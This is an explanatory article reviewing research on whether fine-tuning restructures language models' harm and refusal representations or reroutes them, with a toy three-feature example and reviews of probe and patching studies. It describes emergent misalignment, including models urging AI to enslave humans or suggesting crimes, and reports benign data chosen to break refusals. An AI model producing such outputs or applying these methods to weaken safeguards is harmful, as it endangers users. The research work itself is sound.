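# Does fine-tuning restructure a language model's internal representations and safety gradients, and how could this be tested?

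## What fine-tuning can change inside a language model

Fine-tuning means training an already trained language model further on a smaller, more specific dataset. A company might fine-tune a general chat model on its own support tickets, or on code in a language the model handles badly. The model's developer has usually already trained it to refuse harmful requests and behave decently in conversation. This earlier training does not always survive fine-tuning, even when the new data contain nothing about safety, though people who fine-tune models tend to assume it will.

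Researchers disagree about what has changed inside the model in such cases. Fine-tuning may restructure the model's representations, the patterns of internal activity that encode content such as "this request is harmful". Or it may leave those patterns alone and change only how they affect the answer. A developer who wants to repair the model needs to know which happened, because restoring the patterns' effect on the answer is probably easier than training the model to distinguish harmful requests again. A monitor that uses these patterns to detect harmful requests is also useless once fine-tuning has erased them.

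### Weaker refusals and emergent misalignment

The older of the two findings behind this dispute is that fine-tuning on ordinary data can weaken a model's refusals. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two chat models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, on public datasets such as Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions with helpful answers. They then gave each model 330 harmful instructions and had GPT-4 grade the answers for harmfulness from 1 to 5. One pass through Alpaca raised the share of answers with the worst grade from 5.5% to 31.8% in GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% in Llama-2. Deliberately fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten explicitly harmful examples raised its share to 88.8%, but Alpaca was not designed to weaken safety. Pandey and colleagues call this kind of unintended damage accidental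 vulnerability. Qi and colleagues suggested that the model may forget its safety training, or that training for helpfulness may conflict with harmlessness.

Newer models show the same weakness, though not with all data. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight chat models on benign data to produce 138 versions, and found that 84 of them complied with harmful requests at least 10 percentage points more often than before. Training on Alpaca with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses less compute and is explained below, had this effect in all 21 runs on the seven main models. Training on math word problems or medical exam questions mostly did not. For example, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refuses to give instructions for robbing a bank. After training on 1,600 Alpaca examples, it starts writing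 a numbered plan, but it still refuses after the same amount of training on math problems.

The second finding is that fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can make it misaligned on unrelated ones. Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on coding tasks in which the assistant's answers contained security holes that the user had not asked for and the assistant did not mention. They posted the work in 2025 and published it in *Nature* in January 2026 as *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. According to the publisher's press release, Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the dataset held 6,000 synthetic tasks, and the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code over 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to a set of questions unrelated to code around 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o. For instance,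 when asked for philosophical thoughts, it suggested that AI should enslave humans. Betley and colleagues named the effect emergent misalignment.

The 20% figure is a high estimate. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that it comes from eight questions the original team picked afterwards because the answers were interesting. On the 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but when they repeated the training with a different random seed, only two of 12 open models showed it consistently.

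The experiment's two control datasets make it informative about the inside of the model. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) describe both and test them again in *Conditional misalignment*. The "secure" control keeps the users' requests but replaces the answers with secure code. The "educational" control keeps the insecure answers word for word but changes the requests, so that users ask for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a class on security. Neither control produced broad misalignment in the original experiment, so the insecure code in the answers cannot be the whole explanation. Betley and colleagues proposed that the results differ because of what the answers imply about the assistant, since giving vulnerable code to a teacher who asked for it requires no bad intentions.

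The educational models did learn the task. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) found that they write insecure code about as often as the others. But the control is less clean than it first appeared. When Dubiński and colleagues gave the test questions an educational framing like that of the training data, GPT-4.1 models trained on the educational set gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, compared with near zero on the plain questions. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero either way, and in GPT-4o the educational effect was only 0.3%. In open models, the educational control can also score above the untrained baseline, which is why *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes it as "a graded quantity, not a floor". The contrast with secure code is therefore more reliable than the contrast with educational code.

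A model with weakened refusals produces harmful text when someone asks for it, whereas an emergently misaligned model produces it without being asked. Schreiber and Goldstein gave models the opening "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would" and let them finish the sentence. DeepSeek-V3.1 fine-tuned on secure code wrote "end the friendship", while the same model fine-tuned on insecure code described hunting the person down with a gun. The opening contained no harmful request, so a loss of refusals cannot explain the second answer.

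Fine-tuning can also raise measured misalignment without much change in refusal rates. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment. Misaligned behavior rose in most of the models, while average refusal rates changed by at most about 6 points. Gemma-3-12B became more misaligned even though it refused slightly more often after fine-tuning. The two measures are not fully independent, because the benchmark counts a refusal as a good answer for half of its eight behaviors, so a model that only refuses less can score as more misaligned. Still, an explanation of why fine-tuning weakens refusal does not necessarily explain why it causes misalignment, or vice versa.

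### Layers, directions and gradients

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each possible next token. Nearly all current models are transformers, which are stacks of dozens of layers. At every token position the model keeps a vector, a list of thousands of numbers, and each layer adds something to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream. A layer "reads" from the stream by multiplying it by a matrix of weights, and "writes" to it by adding the result of its computation. Within each layer, attention moves information between token positions, and the MLP works on each position separately. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the stream into scores for the next token. The weights are the fixed numbers in all these matrices,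 and the activations are the numbers the model computes with them, which differ with every prompt.

Because reading and writing are mostly multiplication and addition, researchers can treat a property of the text as a direction in the space of activations. For example, subtracting the average activation over many harmless requests from the average over many harmful ones gives a vector $v$. For a new prompt with activation $x$, the dot product $x \cdot v$ measures how far the prompt lies toward the harmful side. Cao and colleagues summarize earlier work that found two such directions in chat models. The first, at the last token of the user's request, tracks whether the content is harmful. The second, at the last fixed formatting token before the assistant's reply, tracks whether the model is about to refuse.

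A direction in the residual stream has an effect only if some later layer reads it. Elhage and colleagues note that rotating the entire stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. The coordinates therefore have meaning only through the match between what earlier layers write and what later layers read.

Training changes the weights. Fine-tuning on prompts $u_i$ with target answers $a_i$ minimizes a loss,

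$$L(\theta) = -\sum_i \log p(a_i \mid u_i; \theta),$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the weights together. The loss is small when the model finds the target answers likely. Its gradient, $\nabla L$, lists for every weight how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose a little. Each training step moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction, $\Delta\theta = -\eta \nabla L$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Then the computer works out a new gradient on the next batch of examples and repeats.

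Nothing in this loss refers to safety unless the data do. Whether safety suffers is a matter of geometry. Write $S(\theta)$ for the log-likelihood of safe responses to harmful requests. The gradient $\nabla S$ is the safety gradient, the direction in weight space in which a small update would raise that likelihood fastest. One small fine-tuning step changes $S$ by approximately

$$\Delta S \approx -\eta\, \nabla S \cdot \nabla L.$$

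If the two gradients are perpendicular, the step doesn't change safety, to a first approximation. If lowering the loss also lowers $S$, each step reduces safety slightly, even when the examples are harmless. The formula also explains how the educational control could differ from the insecure version even though their answers are identical. The loss depends on $p(a_i \mid u_i)$, so changing the request $u_i$ changes the gradient even when the answer $a_i$ stays the same.

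Many of the experiments in this field update the weights through LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced to save memory. LoRA freezes each original weight matrix $W_0$ and adds a correction made of two thin matrices, so that an input $x$ now produces

$$h = W_0 x + BAx.$$

Training changes only $A$ and $B$. $B$ starts at zero, so the model is initially unchanged. If $B$ has $r$ columns, the correction has rank at most $r$. A full update to one of GPT-3's 12,288 × 12,288 matrices would have about 151 million entries, while a rank-2 correction needs only about 49,000 trained numbers. Hu and colleagues found ranks that low sufficient for some tasks. A rank-1 correction can only add multiples of a single vector to the matrix's output, by an amount that depends on a single direction of its input. Later layers can still spread the effects widely, and Domingues and colleagues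 cite work that produced emergent misalignment with a single rank-1 correction.

### Where a change can sit

Weights are the only part of a language model that fine-tuning always changes, so knowing only that they changed is not very informative. The size of the change can also mislead, since a large change may affect directions that no prompt uses and a small one may flip a decision. Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, measured weight changes layer by layer and found that they were larger toward the output. In OLMo2-13B, an open model, the change roughly doubled from the early layers to the last. This suggests where to look, but it does not show what the changed layers now do differently.

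Fine-tuning can also change the activations. The same study compared OLMo2-32B's activations before and after instruction tuning using CKA, a similarity score that equals 1 when the inputs keep the same pattern of similarities to one another. CKA stayed above 0.98 for most of the model's depth and fell to about 0.94 at the final layer. This suggests that the overall arrangement was stable, but CKA would barely change if fine-tuning altered only one direction out of thousands, and that direction might be the one that carries harmfulness. CKA also does not change under a pure rotation of the space. Activations can also drift without losing any information that bears on safety. In the fine-tunes by Cao and colleagues that weakened refusal, the activation at the request's last token moved by a median of about half the distance between the average harmful and the average harmless request, yet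 harmful and harmless requests stayed as far apart as before along the direction that distinguished them.

Fine-tuning can also change how a model turns activations into output. The activations at a middle layer may stay exactly the same while changed weights in later layers process them differently. Zhao and colleagues came close to testing this when they swapped blocks of layers between a model and its fine-tuned version. The effects were too small to show much about where the changes were. On MMLU, a broad exam benchmark, swapping a fifth of the layers of OLMo2-13B shifted accuracy by a few thousandths.

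The last place fine-tuning can make a change is harder to see, because the change may not show in the model's current answers. Two models can give identical answers to every test prompt but react differently to further training. One may stop refusing harmful requests after training on fifty harmless examples, while the other may do so only after five thousand. In that case, fine-tuning has changed the safety gradient, or how steeply the loss curves around the current weights.

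### A worked example with three numbers

Suppose that at some layer a model holds just three numbers for each prompt: a harm feature, a helpfulness feature, and a third number that is normally zero. The rest of the model computes a refusal margin,

$$m = a \cdot \text{harm} - b \cdot \text{helpfulness} + c \cdot \text{third},$$

with $a = b = 1$ and $c = 0$, and refuses when $m$ is positive. A harmful prompt gives harm 2 and helpfulness 1, so $m = +1$ and the model refuses. A harmless prompt gives harm 0 and helpfulness 1, so $m = -1$ and the model answers.

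Fine-tuning could break the refusal in any of four ways. In rerouting, the weight $a$ falls to 0, so the harm feature is still there but no longer affects the output. In amplification, helpfulness rises to 3 on all prompts and outweighs harm. In loss, the harm feature drops to 0 even for harmful prompts. In rotation, the value 2 moves from the harm feature to the third number, which does not affect the output because $c = 0$. The margin on the harmful prompt is $2 - 3 = -1$ under amplification and $0 - 1 = -1$ in the other three cases, so all four models comply with it. All four also still answer the harmless prompt, so counting refusals cannot distinguish them. Qi and colleagues suggested two causes, forgetting and the pull of helpfulness, which correspond to loss and amplification, and their harmfulness rates fit either.

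Looking inside the model does distinguish the four. One tool is a probe, a simple classifier trained to read a property from the activations. An old probe, fitted on the original model and left unchanged, outputs "harmful" when the harm feature exceeds 1. A refitted probe can use any of the new model's three numbers to detect harm. The other tool is activation patching, in which we run the original model on the harmful prompt, copy its activations (2, 1, 0) into the fine-tuned model, and let the fine-tuned model finish the computation with its own weights.

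| Change | Activations on the harmful prompt | Old probe | Refitted probe | Margin after the patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rerouting | (2, 1, 0) | harmful | finds harm | −1, complies |
| Amplification | (2, 3, 0) | harmful | finds harm | +1, refuses |
| Loss | (0, 1, 0) | harmless | finds nothing | +1, refuses |
| Rotation | (0, 1, 2) | harmless | finds harm | +1, refuses |

No single column distinguishes all four changes. Probes for harm cannot distinguish rerouting from amplification, because harm is equally readable in both. The patch identifies rerouting, because correct activations do not help a model that ignores them, but it cannot distinguish the other three changes from each other. A narrower patch that copies one value at a time can distinguish more. Copying only the harm value into the amplified model leaves it at $2 - 3 = -1$, while copying only the helpfulness value restores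 the refusal.

The four models behave the same today, but they also differ in how they respond to further training, and would need quite different amounts of it to refuse harmful prompts. Suppose a developer trains the weights $a$, $b$ and $c$ to refuse the harmful prompt, with the activations held fixed. The gradient of the margin is then (harm, −helpfulness, third), and one step of size 0.25 raises the margin by 0.25 times the sum of the squares of those three numbers. For the rerouted model that is $0.25 \times (4 + 1) = 1.25$, which brings the margin to $+0.25$ and makes the model refuse. The rotated model gains the same 1.25, through $c$. The amplified model gains $0.25 \times (4 + 9) = 3.25$, which brings it to $+2.25$. The model that lost the harm feature gains only 0.25 and still complies. Further steps would not really help it, because its activations for harmful and harmless prompts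 are now identical, so any weights that make it refuse one make it refuse the other. Its earlier layers would have to learn to detect harm again.

These tests can also give a false alarm after a rotation. Suppose the harm value moves to the third number and the output now depends on it there, with $a = 0$ and $c = 1$. The margin on the harmful prompt is $2 - 1 = +1$, so the model refuses as before. This is the harmless rotation that Elhage and colleagues describe. Yet the old probe classifies the prompt as harmless, and patching in the original activations gives $0 - 1 = -1$, which breaks the refusal. The old probe's failure is therefore evidence that the layout has changed, but it doesn't show whether safety has changed.

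A real fine-tune may not fit neatly into one of the four categories. Cao and colleagues ran both kinds of probe on their 138 models and measured how much of the original gap between harmful and harmless requests each probe still found, with 1 meaning all of it. In the models whose refusals had weakened, both probes found the full gap at the last token of the request, with a median of 1.03. At the last formatting token, just before the answer begins, the old probe found 0.38 and the refitted probe 0.67. Refitting recovered some of what the old probe missed, as it would after a rotation, but not everything, so part of the gap had shrunk, which is partial loss. At the request's last token, the same models look like cases of rerouting, because the probes still fully detect harm despite the weaker refusals. The category therefore depends on where in the network one looks, since a change in how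 one layer reads the residual stream also changes what the stream contains for every later layer.

Cao and colleagues acknowledge another limit of probes, which can show that information is present in the activations but not that the model uses it. The rerouted toy model is the extreme case, because both probes score perfectly on it even though it puts zero weight on the feature they detect. Cao and colleagues therefore make no causal claim about either token position. Testing whether the shrunken gap before the answer causes the lost refusals, or only accompanies them, would require intervening on the activations and checking whether the refusals return.

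## The view that fine-tuning mainly changes how representations reach the output

On the rerouting view, a fine-tuned model that answers a request it used to refuse usually still represents that request as harmful. The view is plausible partly because fine-tuning is brief. With a few hundred examples, training can probably lower the loss faster by reusing what the model already computes than by rebuilding it.

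### Wrappers around old capabilities

The idea goes back to experiments on models small enough for researchers to know what was in them. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, asked whether fine-tuning gives a model new capabilities or only changes how it uses old ones. They trained a small transformer on tasks such as counting how often a, b or c occurs in a string of letters. Then they fine-tuned it to count only b, and deliberately made b occur exactly once more than a in some or all of the fine-tuning strings. A model that can already count a can use a shortcut on these strings by counting a and adding one.

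Models that had rarely practiced counting b took the shortcut. Jain and colleagues call the added step a wrapper. If $f$ is the old capability, the fine-tuned model computes $g(f(x))$, where $g$ is a small change, usually in the later half of the network. A linear probe could still recover the count of a from such a model's intermediate activations, even though its answers no longer showed the ability to count a. Deleting 5 to 15 neurons brought the old ability back, while accuracy on the new task fell.

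They also retrained the models on the original task and timed the recovery. Models that had taken the shortcut needed about 3,000 steps, compared with 4,500 for a control that had never learned to count a. That is a fairly modest advantage, so the probe and the deleted neurons are better evidence for a wrapper than the speed of recovery. Models with more practice counting b recovered within 100 to 1,000 steps. The result also depended on a low learning rate during fine-tuning. At a hundredth of the pretraining rate, the probe could still read the old count, but at a tenth it lost accuracy in the models that took the shortcut.

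In a second experiment, Jain and colleagues trained models to write short, simple stories with features such as plot twists, then fine-tuned them to leave twists out. After two of the three fine-tuning methods, 31% to 69% of the stories still had a twist. The third method cut the share to 12%, the same as in a control model whose pretraining data had no twists. They then trained both kinds of model to write twists. After 30 steps, 44% or 56% of the fine-tuned models' stories had a twist, depending on the learning rate used in the earlier fine-tuning, compared with 31% of the control's. After 300 steps, the figures were 81% or 69%, compared with 44%. Both kinds of model had written twists equally often before this training, so the difference must come from something that fine-tuning had not removed.

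Jain and colleagues applied this view to safety training, which is itself a form of fine-tuning. In their account, pretraining gives a model an ability, such as planning a bank robbery, and safety training wraps that ability in a refusal. Later fine-tuning on an unrelated task can unintentionally remove the wrapper.

In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-Tuning?*, Jain et al. (2024) studied how safety training builds the wrapper, using synthetic requests that pair a task, such as "design", with a safe or unsafe object, such as a cycle or a bomb. They compared three methods of safety training. All three made small changes to the MLP weights that moved unsafe inputs toward the null space of those weights (the inputs that a matrix maps to zero), so the activations for safe and unsafe inputs formed separate clusters. Activations for jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around safety training,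 were closer to the safe cluster. Jain et al. confirmed parts of this in Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B. The weight changes are as small as the wrapper hypothesis predicts, but besides redirecting an existing signal, they create a new difference in the activations, which later fine-tuning could erase.

Refusal also seems to depend on few components. In *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*, Li and Kim (2024) argue that safety training teaches a model little more than to choose between fulfilling and refusing a request, along with some stock refusals. They removed the 1.3% of computing units in Llama-2-7B-Chat that mattered most for safety and least for other tasks. The attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer, rose from 10% to 66%, while average accuracy on ordinary benchmarks fell only from 58.3% to 56.9%. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, removing 1.4% raised attack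 success from 15.5% to 86.5%. However, when Li and Kim compared hidden states layer by layer, they found a preference for refusing in the earliest layers as well as the latest, so any wrapper would not be confined to the late layers.

Fine-tuning may be similarly shallow in today's frontier models. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that efforts to shape the character of Anthropic's model, Claude, often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. A wrapper that covers only some inputs would produce this pattern, but so would a new representation that only some prompts activate, and behavioral evidence alone cannot distinguish the two.

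### Separate directions for harm and refusal

Rerouting is possible only if a model represents harm separately from its decision to refuse, since otherwise it could not stop refusing and still represent harm. Earlier work had not established that models keep the two separate. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, took the difference between a chat model's average activations on harmful and on harmless instructions, and removed that direction from every layer and token position. Models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions began to comply. Adding the direction made them refuse harmless instructions. Many researchers then assumed that the direction also represented harmfulness.

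In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption on harmful requests that a model had answered and harmless ones that it had refused. The activations still grouped by harmfulness at the last token of the request and by refusal at the last formatting token. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the harmfulness and refusal directions was only about 0.1, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical.

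Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction to a harmless request makes the model refuse, so counting refusals cannot distinguish their effects. Zhao, Huang and colleagues therefore appended a question to each request asking whether it could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. For a request to make a cake, the model normally answers "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction did not change it. For a request to make a bomb, adding the refusal direction changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No". The refusal direction therefore looks more like a push toward the wording of a refusal than a judgment about harm. A commenter on the team's online post objected that answering "No" isn't the same as declining to answer. The team replied that "refusal direction" is mainly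 a functional name, and that the direction may work by triggering refusal tokens.

They then fine-tuned models on harmful requests with compliant answers. The models stopped refusing, but the harmfulness signal at the end of the request hardly changed. This comes close to demonstrating the rerouting pattern directly, though the fine-tuning data was designed to break refusal.

Cao and colleagues found the same pattern with probes after fine-tuning on harmless data. At the request's last token, the probes separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly, even in a version of Ministral-8B that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. Cao and colleagues also asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for the most effective tools for scraping email addresses. On a scale where 0 is the average harmless request and 1 is the average harmful one, this request scored 0.84 at its last token before fine-tuning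 on Alpaca and 0.90 afterwards. At the last formatting token, its score fell from 0.65 to 0.01, and the fine-tuned model listed the tools.

Across all 138 fine-tuned versions, those whose harmful compliance rose more kept less separation at the last formatting token, with a rank correlation of −0.87. But the representation of harm was not completely intact. On requests from datasets the probes had never seen, the models with weakened refusals kept a median of 0.84 of the separation at the request's last token and 0.46 at the last formatting token. Part of the near-perfect score on the main test therefore comes from differences between the datasets that supplied the harmful and harmless requests.

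If a fine-tuned model refuses less often but its internal harm signal remains, some other signal may have grown stronger. In *DataShield*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for such a signal in Llama3-8B-Instruct. They computed a harm-perception direction from harmless and harmful prompts, and a compliance direction from harmful answers and refusals to the same prompts. The two directions were nearly perpendicular in the middle layers. After benign fine-tuning with LoRA, the representations of harmful prompts moved far along the compliance direction but only slightly toward the harmless end of the harm-perception direction.

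This comparison is weaker than it looks because the two directions have different scales, so a larger shift along one need not mean a larger effect. Cao and colleagues avoid the problem by dividing the shift by the original gap between the classes. Zhang and colleagues also concede that a small shift cannot show whether the model now classifies harmful prompts as harmless. They rely instead on a two-dimensional plot of the activations, where harmful and harmless prompts remain apart after fine-tuning.

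Their better evidence comes from an experiment in selecting training data. They scored every example in Dolly, a public set of instructions and answers, by how far its answer would pull the model along the compliance direction. Fine-tuning on the 1,000 highest-scoring examples raised attack success on one benchmark from 12.75% to 91%, compared with 37% for random examples. Fine-tuning on the 1,000 lowest-scoring examples lowered it to 2%, making the model safer than it was before fine-tuning. A direction measured before fine-tuning therefore predicted which harmless data would make the model less safe. But high-scoring answers tended to be longer, so the score may partly reflect style.

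In the three-number example, these results fit amplification better than the strict form of rerouting. If amplification is correct, a developer repairing the model would need to reduce the competing signal instead of reconnecting the old one.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues suggest that the separation between harmfulness and refusal might also help explain emergent misalignment. They found that harmfulness directions differ between categories of risk, while refusal directions are more similar. Fine-tuning that weakens refusal in one category could therefore weaken it in all of them. This would explain why a model complies too readily with harmful requests, but it would hardly explain why its answers to harmless requests mention enslaving humans.

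*HARC* (2026) also found separable directions for harmfulness and refusal, and proposed a fine-tuning method that couples them. Jailbreaks suppressed both directions before the model began its answer, which fits less well with the view that fine-tuning only changes how representations reach the output.

### One hundred harmless examples

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) make the most detailed case for rerouting in *When Safety Routing Breaks*. They argue that safety training mostly teaches a model to connect existing representations of harmful content to refusals, and that benign fine-tuning disrupts this connection in the last few layers. They worked with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They also gave two versions of each model extra safety training, one on 256 examples and the other on about 10,000. All four versions started with an attack success rate of 0% on the HEx-PHI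 benchmark.

Fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples was enough to undo this. After five passes through them, attack success in the Llama versions rose to 85.7% with the smaller amount of extra safety training and 59.6% with the larger. In Qwen, it rose to 72.4% and 67.5%. Fine-tuning on Dolly had a similar effect. In a Llama version whose safety training used preference pairs (DPO), attack success rose from 0% to 67%, and using 5,000 examples raised it by less than one more percentage point.

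If fine-tuning only disrupts the path to refusal, other abilities should survive. The table shows how well they survived in the two original models, which had no extra safety training. Random guessing scores about 25% on MMLU.

| Model | Fine-tuning on Alpaca | Attack success | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | none | 6.2% | 68.6% |
| | all weights, 100 examples | 75.4% | 55.0% |
| | all weights, 5,000 examples | 71.2% | 28.0% |
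| | LoRA, 100 examples | 2.4% | 68.2% |
| | LoRA, 5,000 examples | 44.8% | 65.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | none | 7.3% | 74.3% |
| | all weights, 100 examples | 63.6% | 69.7% |
| | all weights, 5,000 examples | 57.9% | 50.6% |
| | LoRA, 100 examples | 4.5% | 74.2% |
| | LoRA, 5,000 examples | 9.1% | 71.7% |

Full fine-tuning on 100 examples lowered Llama's MMLU score by almost 14 points, and 5,000 examples lowered it nearly to chance. Losses this large are hard to describe as a selective change to refusals. Qwen fits the argument better, because its attack success rose by 56 points while MMLU fell by less than five. Llama also fits better after LoRA on 5,000 examples, when attack success was 45% and MMLU had fallen by about three points.

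The LoRA runs also show that the 100 examples are not enough by themselves to cause the collapse. With the same data and about as many training steps, LoRA left the attack success rate against the original Llama at 2.4%, lower than before fine-tuning. The collapse therefore depends heavily on how freely training can change the weights. Guo and colleagues reach a similar conclusion, because even examples selected to conflict least with safety broke refusals under full fine-tuning.

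To see what happens inside, they used a method called the logit lens. It applies the model's final matrix to the residual stream after an earlier layer, which shows what the model would favor if it stopped there. Guo and colleagues did this at the position where the model predicts the first token of its answer, and computed a margin at each layer $\ell$,

$$m_\ell = \max_{t \in R} z_\ell(t) - \max_{t \in C} z_\ell(t),$$

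where $z_\ell(t)$ is the score of token $t$, $R$ is a set of tokens typical of refusals, and $C$ is a set typical of compliance. A positive margin means that refusal is ahead.

Guo and colleagues compared the version with 10,000 safety examples before and after fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples. Before fine-tuning, the refusal score rose through the late layers and overtook the compliance score near the output. Afterwards, the refusal score still rose, but the compliance score rose earlier and went higher, so the average margin of refusal over compliance never became positive. They describe the refusal signal as overridden, which is again closer to amplification.

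The finding only partly supports their view. A high score for words like "sorry" shows that a tendency to refuse survives, but not that a representation of harm does. The scores are also averages over many prompts. The Llama version still withheld harmful answers to about 40% of HEx-PHI after this fine-tuning, so some of the surviving refusal signal may come from prompts the model continued to refuse. Splitting the averages by how the model answered would show whether it does.

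### What the patching shows

The logit lens only observes, so Guo and colleagues also intervened with activation patching. They copied the original's activation after layer $\ell$ into the fine-tuned model at the position of the first answer token, and measured the effect as

$$\text{Effect}(\ell) = \frac{m^{(\ell)} - m^{\text{tuned}}}{m^{\text{original}} - m^{\text{tuned}}},$$

where $m^{(\ell)}$ is the final margin after the patch. An effect of 1 means that the patch restored the original margin completely. At the last layer the effect was 96.9%, and the reverse patch, from the fine-tuned model into the original, turned the original's margin negative. Guo and colleagues conclude that the computation in the final layer is the main cause of the change.

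That conclusion does not follow, because only a normalization step and the final matrix come between the last layer and the scores. If fine-tuning barely changed those two, inserting the original model's last-layer activation must give almost exactly the original scores, wherever in the network the damage occurred. Even if fine-tuning had erased all information about harm in the fifth layer, the patch at the last layer would still restore nearly the whole margin, because it overwrites the effects of all earlier changes. The 96.9% result therefore rules out the final matrix as the main source of the change, but it doesn't show which earlier layers caused it.

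The results at earlier layers are more informative. The patch's effect grew with depth and became large only toward the last layers. The fine-tuned model often failed to refuse even with original activations in its middle layers, as rerouting predicts. But the patch changed only one token position, so later layers could still use attention to bring in altered activations from the rest of the prompt. The patched position also may not have collected the information about harm by the middle layers. Copying the activations at every position would remove this ambiguity, because everything up to the patched layer would then come from the original model.

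Cao and colleagues' measurements suggest that the change begins well before the last layer. At the last formatting token, models with weakened refusals diverged from the others between 30% and 69% of the way through the network, and by the halfway point in five of eight models. Guo and colleagues place the main disruption in the last layers, partly because the curvature of the safety loss rose most there. But high curvature shows where refusal is sensitive to weight changes, which may not be where fine-tuning altered the signal.

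### How quickly refusals come back

Guo and colleagues found that refusals lost in fine-tuning were easy to restore. Ten safety examples brought attack success back to 0% after fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, and 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000. They infer that the representations relevant to safety had survived, since ten examples could hardly have taught them again from scratch.

Fast relearning is weaker evidence than this suggests. Jain and colleagues could interpret their recovery times because they had a control model that had never had the ability. The matching control here would be a pretrained model without safety training, given the same ten examples. Cao and colleagues cite work showing that such models already distinguish harmful from harmless requests, so this control might also learn to refuse quickly. In that case, the recovery would show that pretraining had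 supplied a usable representation of harm, but would reveal little about whether fine-tuning had destroyed anything that safety training added. A damaged representation could also be easy to rebuild if most of its components remained.

Guo and colleagues also restored many refusals without training, by making the answer begin with a phrase such as "I'm sorry". This cut attack success from 85.7% to 34.9% in the Llama version trained with 256 safety examples, and from 59.6% to 2.1% in the version trained with 10,000. A fixed phrase adds no knowledge about safety, so the ability to continue a refusal must still have been in the weights. The difference between the versions fits this, as the model trained on far more safety examples continued the apology more reliably.

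However, a model could continue an apology without recognizing harm. Text that begins with "I'm sorry" usually goes on to decline something, and a model could learn that from ordinary writing. The same doubt applies to the ten examples, because a model that could no longer tell harmful requests from harmless ones could still reach 0% attack success by refusing everything. Guo and colleagues checked for side effects with MMLU and two other question-answering benchmarks, which do not measure how often a model refuses ordinary requests. A simple test would be to ask both models for a cake recipe, with the unrepaired model's reply already started with "I'm sorry". If both decline, the recovered refusals are no evidence that the representation of harm survived.

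## The view that narrow fine-tuning strengthens a general misalignment feature

A model fine-tuned on insecure code can praise dictators or recommend crimes to people who asked about neither, even though nothing in the fine-tuning data taught it to. According to the amplification view, the model had already learned from internet text how villains, trolls and con artists write. Fine-tuning on bad answers makes it write like them more often, because such characters also give bad answers.

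### Persona features in GPT-4o

The best-known evidence is in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, by Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025). For each of eight topics, including health, law and car maintenance, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers to 6,000 questions and, separately, on correct answers to the same questions. Wrong answers in any topic made the model broadly misaligned, and correct answers did not. For example, after training on bad car advice, the model suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. A version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests became about as misaligned, so the effect does not depend on damage to safety training.

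Reinforcement learning had the same effect on o3-mini, a reasoning model, when the grader rewarded bad advice. A reward is a single number per answer and carries much less information than a written example. Wang and colleagues therefore suspect that training draws on a representation the model already has. The retrained o3-mini's written reasoning sometimes contained references to playing a "bad boy persona".

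Wang and colleagues looked for this representation with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each feature has its own direction in activation space, and researchers interpret it by reading the texts that activate it most. They trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on a middle layer of the GPT-4o base model, the version before chat training.

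The researchers ran GPT-4o and its misaligned versions on 44 prompts and ranked the features by how much their average activation rose in the misaligned versions. They then steered GPT-4o with each of the top 1,000 features by adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the residual stream at every token. The ten strongest features made the original GPT-4o misaligned when added and made the misaligned versions behave better when subtracted, with at most 10% of answers becoming incoherent.

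Wang and colleagues named the most powerful of these features the "toxic persona" feature. In pretraining documents it activates most strongly on quotes from morally questionable characters, and in chat data on jailbreaks in which the user asks the model to play a character. Several of the other features activate on sarcasm, including long passages of deliberately terrible advice.

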